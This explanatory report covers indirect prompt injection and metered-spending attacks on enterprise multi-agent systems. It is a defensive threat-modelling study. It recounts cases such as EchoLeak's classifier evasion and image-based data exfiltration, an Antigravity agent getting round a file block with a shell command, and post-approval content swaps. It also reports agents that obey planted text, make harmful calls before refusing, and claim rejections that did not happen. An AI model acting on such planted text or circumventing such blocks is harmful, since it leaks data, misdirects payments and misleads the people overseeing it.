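# Threat modelling for enterprise multi-agent systems: indirect prompt injection and attacks on metered spending

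## Enterprise agents, threat models and metered billing

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it has finished a task. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that divide a job among themselves. Companies use these systems to run cloud servers, write software and handle finance. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports that they are increasingly used in settings essential to an organisation.

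Enterprise agents read text written by outsiders, including mail, documents and web pages. Their use of models and tools is metered, so the company pays for the quantity they use. An outsider can plant instructions in a document that an agent will open while working for someone else, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. An outsider can also run up the company's metered spending by making the agents do far more paid work than a task needs. Any attack that harms the victim through such spending is an economic attack, and a single planted document can be used for both kinds of attack.

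An ordinary chatbot produces text for a person to use, while an agent acts on other software without a person involved at each step. Security agencies from five countries make this distinction in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They add that an agent inherits the weaknesses of its language model, including prompt injection. An error that would only produce faulty text in a chatbot can lead an agent to make a wrong payment.

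### The agent loop

Most agents work by the same cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a clerk asks an agent whether the company has already paid a certain invoice.

1. The program around the model assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions from the developer, a description of each available tool, and the clerk's question.
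2. The program sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, meaning a request to outside software. Here it might ask for a search of the payments database.
4. If the model asked for a tool call, the program runs the search. It then appends the request and the result to the prompt and goes back to step 2.
5. If the model returned an answer, the program shows it to the clerk and stops.

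A model's context is all the text it receives for one call. Codex sends the complete conversation history with every call, so the model receives each result again at every later step. Bolin points out that the amount of data Codex sends therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. One user question can lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the context window, which is the largest number of tokens (roughly, short words or parts of words) that a model can handle in one call. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step OpenAI calls compaction. This saves tokens but may lose the record of who wrote what.

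That record contains little detail to begin with. Codex gives each item in its opening prompt a role, which is system, developer, user or assistant in decreasing order of weight, so a developer's instruction should outrank a user's. Codex adds tool results to the same list only as tool output, regardless of who wrote the web page or database entry they came from, and models do not reliably distinguish such data from commands.

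### Several agents and their tools

Companies split work among agents partly because one agent with every tool performs badly. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, cite tests in which agents with more than twenty tools picked the wrong one up to half the time, though they caution that the rate varies with the model and the set of tools. The usual remedy is a set of specialist agents, each with a few tools, under an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. Each specialist runs its own loop with its own context. The orchestrator uses a specialist much as it would use a tool, by sending a request and adding the reply to its own context.

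According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the model can coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, and even more than a thousand, on engineering work that lasts for days. Fan-out occurs when one step of a task starts several further calls or agents. Agents also commonly share memory, a store that several of them can read and write and that may outlast the run, so a note that one agent saves on Monday can enter another agent's context on Thursday.

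Nguyen and colleagues distinguish multi-agent systems by their shared memory, messages between agents and delegated authority over tools, and argue that this combination makes human approval harder. A reviewer may see one agent's general intention on the screen while a second agent calls a payment service and a third changes a financial database. In another example, a button for scheduling follow-up emails covers five separate tools, one of which queries 50,000 customer records. These examples are scenarios. The researchers generated their list of threats with the help of AI and had a specialist review it, so the list indicates where to look but not how often such problems occur.

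Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting to tools that others run. MCP's *Architecture overview* describes the AI application as the host, which opens one client for each server. A server is a program that offers tools, data or ready-made prompts. It may run on the same machine as the host or on another company's computers.

The client first asks the server for a list of its tools, and the server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and required input format. The application merges the lists from all its servers and gives the combined list to the model. When the model requests a call, the client sends the tool's name and inputs, and the server returns a result, such as a sentence about the weather. The server's operator therefore writes text that reaches the model before any call, in the tool descriptions,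 and after each call, in the results.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation specifies that MCP clients keep servers separate from one another. This separation applies to the connections, but the standard leaves each application to manage the context, where text from all the servers may appear together. Protection for tools is also uneven. Codex runs its own commands in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses they can reach, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own limits.

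Tools do come with some of the needed information. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, so the application can run read-only tools immediately and ask the user before running destructive ones. In a March post on these labels, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reserved automatic approval for tools from trusted servers, which is sensible because the server supplies the label. A new version of the standard followed in July, when the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits. Remote requests now include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway, a checkpoint through which a company routes its traffic, can count or block calls to a tool without opening the message.

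### How providers bill for models and tools

Model providers charge by the token, with one price for input (everything in the context) and a higher one for output (everything the model writes). If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge a lower price for the repeated text, called cached input. Agent loops benefit from this because each prompt is the previous one with something added at the end. The prices below come from the late-2026 lists on Anthropic's *Pricing* page and from OpenAI.

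| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |

*US dollars per million tokens.*

Output costs five times as much as fresh input throughout. The price of cached input ranges from a tenth of the fresh price for GPT-6 Astra to a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. Storing text in the cache carries a surcharge, which at Anthropic is 25% of the input price for five minutes of storage and 100% for an hour.

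The discount is also easy to lose. It requires an exact match from the beginning of the prompt, and tool descriptions sit near the beginning. Bolin describes an early bug in Codex that broke the match by listing MCP tools in an inconsistent order. He also notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation, which can cause a long history to be billed at full price. An outside party that runs a server can therefore affect the bill even if the agent never calls the server's tools.

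Anthropic gives an example bill for a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 on its hosted agent service. The session uses 50,000 input tokens, which cost $0.20, and 15,000 output tokens, which cost $0.30. Running time adds $0.08, for a total of $0.58. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to about $0.43. Many teams give little attention to a single run because it costs so little.

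Tools add to the bill through tokens and, in some cases, a charge per call. Their descriptions, the model's requests to them and their results all count as tokens. Making Anthropic's set of browser tools available adds about 6,600 input tokens to a request. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, and OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 searches of a customer's stored files. The model decides when to search and can do so several times within one request, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, so the user does not fix the number of searches. The results count as input in the current turn and in later ones.

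Document length matters as much as the number of calls, and the writer of a document chooses its length. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form is 125,000. At the fresh price for Claude Opus 5.5, reading the page costs one cent and reading the paper costs fifty cents. With Claude Haiku 5.5, every token in a prompt costs five times as much once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, so a prompt of exactly 100,000 tokens costs one cent and a prompt of 125,000 costs a little over six cents.

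### Threat modelling

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, who could harm it, by what path, and what stops them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about security and privacy. These representations are usually diagrams and lists, so a team can begin before it has written any code. The analysis follows four questions that Adam Shostack introduced in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, according to course material from Tufts University.

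The first question was "What are you building?" in the book's introduction (Packt, *How To Use This Book*). It later became "What are we working on?", which also fits a system already in service. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) uses the later wording. According to a textbook from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, an answer covers the users, the components that act, the data, and the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Practitioners also list assets (the things worth protecting) and entry points (the places where an outsider can put data or requests into the system).

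A data-flow diagram shows these on one page, with boxes for outside parties, circles for programs, another symbol for data stores, arrows for data moving between them, and dashed lines for trust boundaries. For this reason, OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security, groups diagramming techniques under the first question.

The second question is what can go wrong. A team can answer it by following each arrow that crosses a dashed line and working out what a hostile sender could put there and how far it would travel. The third is what to do about each problem, whether to change the design, add a control or accept the risk. The fourth is whether the work succeeded. Its wording has changed from "a decent job of analysis" in Shostack's book to "a good enough job" in the Manifesto and "a good job" in his 2024 paper. Answering it for agents requires testing, because the same model may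 resist an attack on one attempt and fail on the next.

Agents are somewhat harder to represent in the diagram. Nguyen and colleagues argue that most security frameworks assume software follows a fixed path and has clear boundaries, and that neither holds when agents influence one another through shared context. Drawing each agent as a single circle hides where outside text mixes with the company's instructions. It helps to draw each agent's context as a separate data store and to label every incoming arrow with who can write the text. The Manifesto favours several partial views of a system over one perfect picture, and it cautions against focusing on adversaries, assets or techniques alone.

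### An accounts-payable system

An imaginary manufacturer uses five agents for routine work in accounts payable, the department that settles suppliers' invoices. When a supplier sends an invoice to a shared mailbox, the mail reader extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the order number and the bank account, and saves them to shared memory. The research agent then looks the supplier up in a paid company-information service, through a remote MCP server, to confirm that the firm exists and is still trading. The checking agent compares the invoice with the purchase order. If they agree, the payment agent drafts a bank transfer, and a clerk releases it. The orchestrator starts each agent in turn, handles mismatches and writes the summary that the clerk reads.

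| Agent | Tools | Permissions | Text that outsiders can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Mailbox, document reader, shared memory | Read mail and attachments; save invoice details; cannot send mail | **Direct:** subject lines, messages, attachments |
| Research agent | Company-information service, shared memory | Make paid queries; save findings | **Direct:** company profiles, the service's tool descriptions and results. **Indirect:** supplier's name from the invoice |
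| Checking agent | Purchase-order database, shared memory | Read orders; save a verdict; cannot change orders | **Indirect:** invoice details in shared memory |
| Payment agent | Supplier register, bank's drafting tool, shared memory | Read bank details on file; draft transfers; cannot release them | **Indirect:** amount and account number from the invoice |
| Orchestrator | Tools to start and message agents, shared memory | Start any agent any number of times; write the clerk's summary; no access to mail, orders or bank | **Indirect:** replies and notes from the other agents |

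Two of the five agents read outsiders' text directly, and the other three receive some of it indirectly. Anyone who knows the address can write to the mailbox. The company-information service can also carry outsiders' text, even though the manufacturer pays for it. It may return descriptions that firms have supplied about themselves, and its operator controls the tool description. The purchase-order database and the supplier register hold only what staff have entered, but the payment agent sees the account number on the invoice as well as the one in the register, and in this design the model chooses between them.

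The most obvious assets are the money in the bank account, the confidential mail and the prices in the purchase orders. The supplier register is also an asset because a false entry would misdirect every later payment. So is the manufacturer's secret key for its model provider, since anyone who holds it can run models at the company's expense. The budget for tokens and queries should be listed separately because an outsider can drain it without stealing or altering any data.

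Text crosses a trust boundary when it passes from the mailbox into the mail reader's context, and again when it passes from the service into the research agent's context. A less visible crossing happens in shared memory, where the checking agent treats the mail reader's notes on a stranger's document as fact. The last two crossings, from the payment agent to the bank's drafting tool and from the clerk's approval to the transfer, lead to payment. The clerk is the only human check, and relies on a summary by a model whose context contains text that came from the supplier.

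The manufacturer pays for every model call and every company query. Suppose an ordinary invoice takes about twenty model calls across the five agents and one company query costing $1. Each later call's context includes whatever the earlier steps added. The research agent decides how many queries an invoice needs, and its permission to use the service sets no maximum.

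## How text that an agent reads becomes an instruction

### Why input checks miss planted instructions

Software has long checked what outsiders type into it. The best-known attack that these checks prevent is SQL injection. SQL, the language programs use to query databases, has a strict grammar in which a quotation mark ends a piece of text. If a program pastes a supplier's name from a web form into a query, an outsider can type a quotation mark to end the name early, and the database then treats the rest of the entry as a command.

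Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a query with an empty slot for the user's input, such as a name, and the database parses the query without that input. It then treats whatever fills the slot as a value, even if it looks like SQL. This creates a syntactic boundary, which separates data from commands by the form of the message rather than its meaning.

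A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, with no separate slots for instructions and data, and predicts what comes next. The labels that mark a passage as a user's question or a tool result are also tokens in that sequence. Training makes a model more likely to give each passage its intended weight, but does not guarantee that it will.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. He wrote the post after noticing that many web-security specialists misunderstood the problem. People who know SQL injection expect a fix like the parameterised query, and he doubts that one will ever exist for language models. Developers can try to detect injected prompts, train models to favour genuine instructions, or mark which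 passages are data. In his view, these methods all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the models don't have, so some risk will always remain.

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he explains that he named it after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted material. David C agrees with him about the cause but objects to the remedy that the name suggests.

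David C's argument is about guarantees, so good test results do not refute it. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* reports that all 720 attempts against Anthropic's coding agent failed in a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned. This result is evidence of a much lower risk. Willison still wanted independent confirmation, and he described an attack through a malicious software package that he thought the agent might miss.

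Format checks can confirm that an invoice's amount is a number and that its account number has the right length, but they can't detect a false remark. An honest supplier may write in the remarks that its bank details have changed, and a fraudster can write the same sentence. Blocking suspicious phrases helps little, since an attacker can rephrase.

Iyer (2026) calls such attacks semantic because they work through meaning without breaking any rule of syntax. In *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection*, he compared two detectors on 2,500 synthetic records of agent activity. One relied largely on telltale phrases and the other on the sequence of tool calls and results. The phrase-based detector scored 0.39 on tool hijacking, a type of attack absent from both detectors' training, while the other scored 0.85. Guessing would score 0.5. Synthetic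 records may be easier to classify than real ones, and he did not test attackers who adapt to the detector.

### The four stages of an injection

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which an outsider plants text where a model will later retrieve it. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. The paper compares reading planted text to running a stranger's code, and demonstrates attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built with GPT-4. In the Bing case, the chat assistant followed instructions hidden from the user on an open web page. The study consists of worked examples, so it shows that the attack is possible but does not measure how often it succeeds.

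An indirect injection has four stages: planting, ingestion, interpretation and action. The attacker's control shrinks from one to the next.

At the planting stage, the attacker must be able to write to something the agent will read. This often takes no special access, because anyone can email an invoice to the manufacturer's shared mailbox or put up a web page.

Ingestion happens when the program adds the planted text to a model's context. The attacker cannot trigger this step, so they have to predict when it will happen. The manufacturer's mail reader opens every message, so the attacker can plant text in any invoice. An assistant that searches for relevant passages is harder to reach because the planted text must match something a user asks about. Greshake and colleagues also describe attacks in which the victim copies text from the attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot.

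At the interpretation stage, the attack works only if the model treats the text as an instruction to carry out. The attacker usually controls nothing in the context except the wording of that text, but each attempt takes little effort, and a message that fails once may work the next time. The attacker may not need to spell out each step, since Greshake and colleagues observed that a model given only a goal could sometimes work out the actions itself.

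At the action stage, the attack can succeed only if the company has given the agent a tool that does what the attacker wants and permission to use it. An attacker who wants data also needs a route for the data to come back. To estimate the possible damage, David C advises imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

### Channels into the context

| Channel | Who can write there | When the text reaches an agent |
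|---|---|---|
| Mail | Anyone who knows the address | When the agent processes the mailbox or a search finds the message |
| Documents | Whoever wrote or edited the file | When the agent opens the file |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and visitors if they can post | When the agent browses or searches |
| Tickets and code comments | On public projects, often any registered user | When the agent sorts requests or reviews code |
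| Tool results | The tool's operator, and anyone whose text the tool passes on | After each call |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's operator | When the application gives the model its list of tools, before any call |
| Stored memory | Any agent that saves notes, and indirectly anyone whose text it read | In later runs, possibly days afterwards |

Security researchers have demonstrated attacks on commercial products through several of these channels, and Willison has collected many examples. In September 2025, text in a PDF that was invisible to human readers led the agent in Notion, a workplace document service, to collect client names and revenue and send them out in a web search. In Salesforce, a system for managing customers, the planted text came through a public enquiry form and stayed in the company's records until an employee asked the agent about that enquiry.

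An agent in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, acted on a request for cloud credentials in a web page disguised as a technical guide. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to the file that held the credentials, but the agent got around this restriction by reading the file with a general command-line tool.

Tool results are easy to misjudge because a trusted tool can return text that someone else wrote. GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, offers an official MCP server that returns issues, which are public reports and requests that users file on a project. An instruction in a public issue could therefore reach the agent through a server that the company had good reason to trust. The same server could also read private projects and publish changes.

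Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model could copy an injection into its memory, where it could affect later sessions or another application that shares the store. If the mail reader in the accounts-payable system copied an invoice remark to shared memory, the remark would no longer look like part of a stranger's email.

### The confused deputy

Planted text would matter much less if agents had no more power than the people who plant it. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing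 file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the user and the system, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and no user could pass one for the billing file without already having it.

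The payment agent is in the same position as the compiler. It can draft bank transfers, which a supplier cannot do, and it takes the amount and account number from the supplier's invoice. A valid login does not show on whose behalf the agent is acting. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point about credentials in general and advises security teams to check this.

Hardy's compiler followed fixed code, so engineers could find every place where it opened a file and change the rules there. No such repair exists inside a language model, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's idea still works for the tools around the model. If the drafting tool accepted only accounts already in the supplier register, an account number printed on an invoice would have no effect on the payment.

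### Two tests for a dangerous agent

Willison's test for exposure to data theft is whether an agent has access to private data, receives untrusted content and can communicate externally, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. If an agent has all three capabilities, text planted in the untrusted content can direct it to find the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack. External communication is the hardest to identify, because loading an image from a website or showing a user a link can also carry data to an attacker.

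The test ignores other harms, as Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of them. Until developers can reliably detect injections, Meta allows an agent at most two of the following properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

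An agent must have supervision, normally a person's approval, if it needs to read untrusted text, access private data, and either send messages or change state, such as by altering a record or a booking. A new session begins with a fresh context, so planted text does not carry over unless something stores it. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads spam, has access to the user's inbox and sends messages. Its developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or have a person check each draft.

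The payment agent looks fairly safe by Willison's test. It has access to private data and reads some text written by outsiders, but it cannot send anything out of the company by itself because the clerk releases every transfer. It could still draft a transfer to an attacker's account. If the clerk released it, the attacker would gain money but no data, and the trifecta doesn't cover that kind of theft.

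Meta's rule covers this case because the payment agent has all three properties and so needs approval, which the clerk gives. However, the supplier's text can influence the summary the clerk relies on. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly. It also counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious results of an injection. That is reasonable for a travel assistant, but here a false statement that the account matches the register could lead the clerk to release the money.

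The result also depends on how a team classifies shared memory. The payment agent never opens an invoice, and only the company's own agents write to the memory it reads, so a team might call its inputs trusted and give it only properties B and C. The mail reader would have A and B if saving a note does not count as changing state, which Meta does not settle. Both agents would pass, but a stranger's text could still get from the mailbox to the bank's drafting tool. Classifying inputs by who originally wrote them avoids this mistake.

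Neither test covers spending well. Suppose the research agent receives only a supplier's name and holds no private data. It reads company profiles and makes paid queries, so it has properties A and C and passes both tests. Planted text could still lead it to make a thousand queries at $1 each. Willison first welcomed Meta's rule, then added a note to *New prompt injection papers* objecting that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even without private data. For economic attacks, property A alone is enough, because even an agent that only reads documents costs money for every token it reads.

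### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and adding relevant passages to its context. Only people inside the company can use it, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, now part of the security company Cato Networks, found that one email from a stranger could make it leak data from that context. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the finders' account.

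Anyone could plant the instructions by sending the employee a single email. To get it ingested, the researchers wrote a long message covering several ordinary workplace topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) explicitly includes in its threat model that the employee did have to use Copilot.

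Microsoft used a classifier to stop injected prompts before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by addressing their requests to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. The email looked like one person giving another instructions, which is normal in business mail. This is an example of the semantic problem, although the researchers thought detection was difficult but possible.

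The attacker still had to get the data out. Copilot could not send mail, but its answer could include an image. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, and the address it requests can contain data. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed one valid way of writing them. The page also loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the data could leave through that service. The email also contained an instruction not to refer to it, and Copilot's answer did not cite it as a source.

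Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges using a more powerful one to reach protected files, which is the problem Hardy described. Willison counted EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta. Microsoft had worked hard to block external communication, but data could still leave when an answer was displayed. In the accounts-payable system, the page where the clerk reads the summary therefore belongs on the list of places where data can leave.

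The list of approved addresses also failed in the Salesforce case because it contained an expired domain, which the researchers registered and used to receive the data.

EchoLeak resembles an earlier Copilot vulnerability, found in February 2024 and described in *Trust No AI* (2024). Both attacks began with an email and an automatic search of the inbox. The earlier one hid the data in a link that the victim had to click, while EchoLeak required no click. Microsoft fixed the earlier vulnerability in July 2024.

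Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the attack in June, and reported no known exploitation against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. It also describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's research agent when the agent had access to a Gmail account. The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own computers and network could have seen nothing.

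The official records only partly fit the case. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as command injection. Microsoft's later entry, which GCVE reproduces, puts it in a broader class, failure to neutralise "special elements". That class describes the link format that the filter missed, but not the instructions in the email, which were ordinary sentences.

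### Hijacked workflows and changes after approval

EchoLeak was a flaw in one product, but a study of automated workflows suggests that the same pattern is common where companies assemble their own agents. GitHub Actions runs jobs when something happens in a software project, such as a new comment. n8n links mail, databases and other services. Users of both now add agents to their workflows, for example to sort bug reports or review code.

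In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) assumed the attacker was an outsider with no special access who could open an issue, send an email or fill in a form. They looked for workflows in which the outsider's text reached the agent's prompt, and the agent had access to valuable credentials and some way to disclose them. Their software traced a path from the outsider's input to the agent, recorded how the workflow presented that input to the model, and tested which tools the agent could actually use. It then generated attacks and ran them in private copies of the workflows with made-up secrets.

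Of 112,568 GitHub workflows, 4,174 (3.7%) were open to hijacking. The sample came from active projects generally, so the share among workflows that contain an agent is probably higher. The vulnerable workflows used 15 common components, so one weak component could expose many projects. Only eight of 9,154 n8n templates were vulnerable. The models listed in the study are older than the best ones available in late 2026, and newer models might resist more of the attacks.

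One vulnerable component was Google's own, which runs its Gemini agent inside a workflow. An outsider could start the agent by posting a comment that began with the right word. The workflow placed the comment under a heading that marked it as untrusted and limited the agent to a short list of commands, but the researchers still extracted credentials. The heading was only more text in the model's input, so the model could still follow instructions in the comment. The command list was a firm limit, but the permitted commands could read credentials held by the agent program that ran them. Google fixed the flaw.

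One of the n8n cases is a new form of SQL injection. The template lets people query a database through chat, and the researchers used a chat message to make the agent run a harmful query. Parameterised queries offer little protection when the model writes the query itself, because the database receives a valid command from a program that has permission to send it.

Some workflows start only when an authorised person approves them. Fendley and colleagues describe two ways an outsider can get past this check. The outsider can put instructions where the reviewer is unlikely to see them, such as in comments that a web page does not display, or show the reviewer harmless content and change it after approval, before the agent retrieves it. Security engineers call the second method a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. On GitHub it can involve editing a comment or updating the proposed code.

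The approval applies to a link or a comment, but the agent acts on whatever is there later. Accounts payable would have the same weakness if the clerk approved an invoice and the payment agent then fetched the bank details from a web page linked in it, because the supplier could change the page in between. To prevent this, the system would have to save the page as the clerk saw it and give the agent that copy.

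## How often injected instructions succeed

Researchers measure injection by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated test design. In tests from 2026, this rate ranges from 0% to more than half. Some of the spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in test design, so a company cannot apply a published rate to its own agents without knowing how the testers obtained it.

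### Three large tests

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 computing jobs, such as fixing a program or setting up a server. Each model worked in an isolated copy of a computer and could run one command per turn. The researchers planted one of 56 malicious instructions where the agent would find it, such as in a file, a filename or a command's output. The instructions told the agent to steal credentials, corrupt data, create administrator accounts, switch off safeguards or install untrusted software. The team ran each combination of model, job and attack once, for a total of 26,220 runs without any defence.

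*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) is smaller and closer to everyday use. It tests OpenClaw, an agent that handles its owner's mail, chats and files, on a rented server with access to real test accounts, including a Gmail inbox and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The study ran 169 attacks on each of five models. Some asked the agent to forward a summary of private mail, and others asked it to transfer cryptocurrency.

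*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of business software, with working copies of more than 50 services, among them Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Salesforce. An automated attacker wrote injections and revised them for up to ten rounds against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1. The researchers kept the attacks that worked and replayed them unchanged against eight other pairings of model and agent program. In 1,998 of the tasks, an outsider plants the attack while an honest user asks for something ordinary.

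| Test | Agents | Trials | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFUSE | 19 models in one simple command-line agent | 26,220 in all | 3.2% to 41.9%, average 19.6% |
| LivePI | 5 models in OpenClaw | 169 per model | 10.7% to 29.6% |
| DTap, indirect attacks | 8 combinations of model and agent program | 1,998 per combination | 17.7% to 55.7% |

*Results without added defences.*

A Google model has the highest rate in each test: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in INFUSE, Gemini 3.1 Pro in LivePI and Gemini 3 Pro in DTap. The lowest rates in LivePI and DTap belong to Claude Opus 4.6 and to GPT-5.5 running in OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate in INFUSE, 3.2%, but a cost limit cut many of its runs short, and INFUSE warns against reading the figure as resistance. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano have the next lowest rate, 8.4%.

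More capable models are not reliably more resistant to injected instructions. GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 26.3% of its INFUSE runs, three times the rate of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. It often treated the instruction as a required step and carried it out along with the user's request. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so most victims would have received the work they asked for and had little reason to investigate. No model in INFUSE openly refused in more than 1% of runs.

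Newer models from the same company tended to resist better. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded 12.6% of the time against GPT-5.4, about half the rate against GPT-5. In DTap, indirect attacks on OpenClaw succeeded 35.6% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 17.7% with GPT-5.5. All three tests used models older than the best ones on sale in late 2026, so their rates probably overstate the risk with the newest models. They remain relevant to companies that run older or cheaper models for routine steps.

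DTap's rates are high partly because Chen and colleagues included only attacks that had already succeeded against the stand-in agent. The 55.7% for Gemini 3 Pro is the share of those attacks that also worked on it, not an estimate of the chance that an arbitrary hostile email will work. When the researchers told the agents outright to carry out the malicious goals, almost all of them refused, so most of the attacks' success comes from disguising those goals.

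DTap's finance tasks are the closest match to the accounts-payable system. Attack success rates on those tasks ranged from 7.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 60.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. One DTap attack forges an email thread to make it look as if the user has already approved a request. A fraudulent supplier could fake approval for a purchase in the same way.

### What counts as success

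An agent can follow a planted instruction and still fail to do what the attacker wanted. Tests that count any influence on the agent's actions therefore give different rates from tests that count only completed harm.

INFUSE reports both kinds. A language model read the log of each run and judged whether the instruction had changed what the agent did, and a program checked for physical traces such as an altered file or a request to the attacker's server. The average success rate was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the check. The gap was much wider for some models. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 29.9% with the judge and 16.2% with the check, perhaps because it often tried to obey but failed. For GPT-5.4, the check gave the higher rate, at 19.6% compared with 12.6% from the judge.

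People labelled 219 of the runs, and Nguyen and colleagues used kappa to measure how well the judge agreed with them, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The single judge scored 0.53 and tended to miss successful attacks, while a committee of three models from different companies scored 0.92. The 19.6% average came from the single judge, so the true share of affected runs may be higher.

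DTap counts an attack as successful only if the malicious goal is fully achieved, and it checks this directly in the simulated service, for instance by looking for the unauthorised payment in the copy of PayPal. This strict standard makes weak models look more resistant to attack. Indirect prompt injection had a fairly low success rate of 28.5% against GPT-OSS-120B, but the model also completed only 36.2% of ordinary tasks, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it often complied with an attack and then failed to finish it.

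Checking the service also catches a failure that a reader of the final answer would miss. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often made the harmful tool call first and refused afterwards. Chen and colleagues suspect this happens because these programs send several tool calls at once, which leaves the model no chance to think between them. In accounts payable, an agent could report that it had rejected a suspicious request even though it had already drafted the transfer.

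### The channel and the program around the model

Zhao and colleagues broke their results down by the channel that carried the attack.

| Channel (attacks per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
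| Link to a code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web note (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

*LivePI attack success rates.*

The email, document and web-note attacks used the same ten techniques and five goals, so the differences between those rows come mainly from the channel. The attacks on GLM-5 succeeded 6% of the time by email and 50% of the time in a local document. The document was a to-do list for handing over work, which a model might reasonably treat as instructions.

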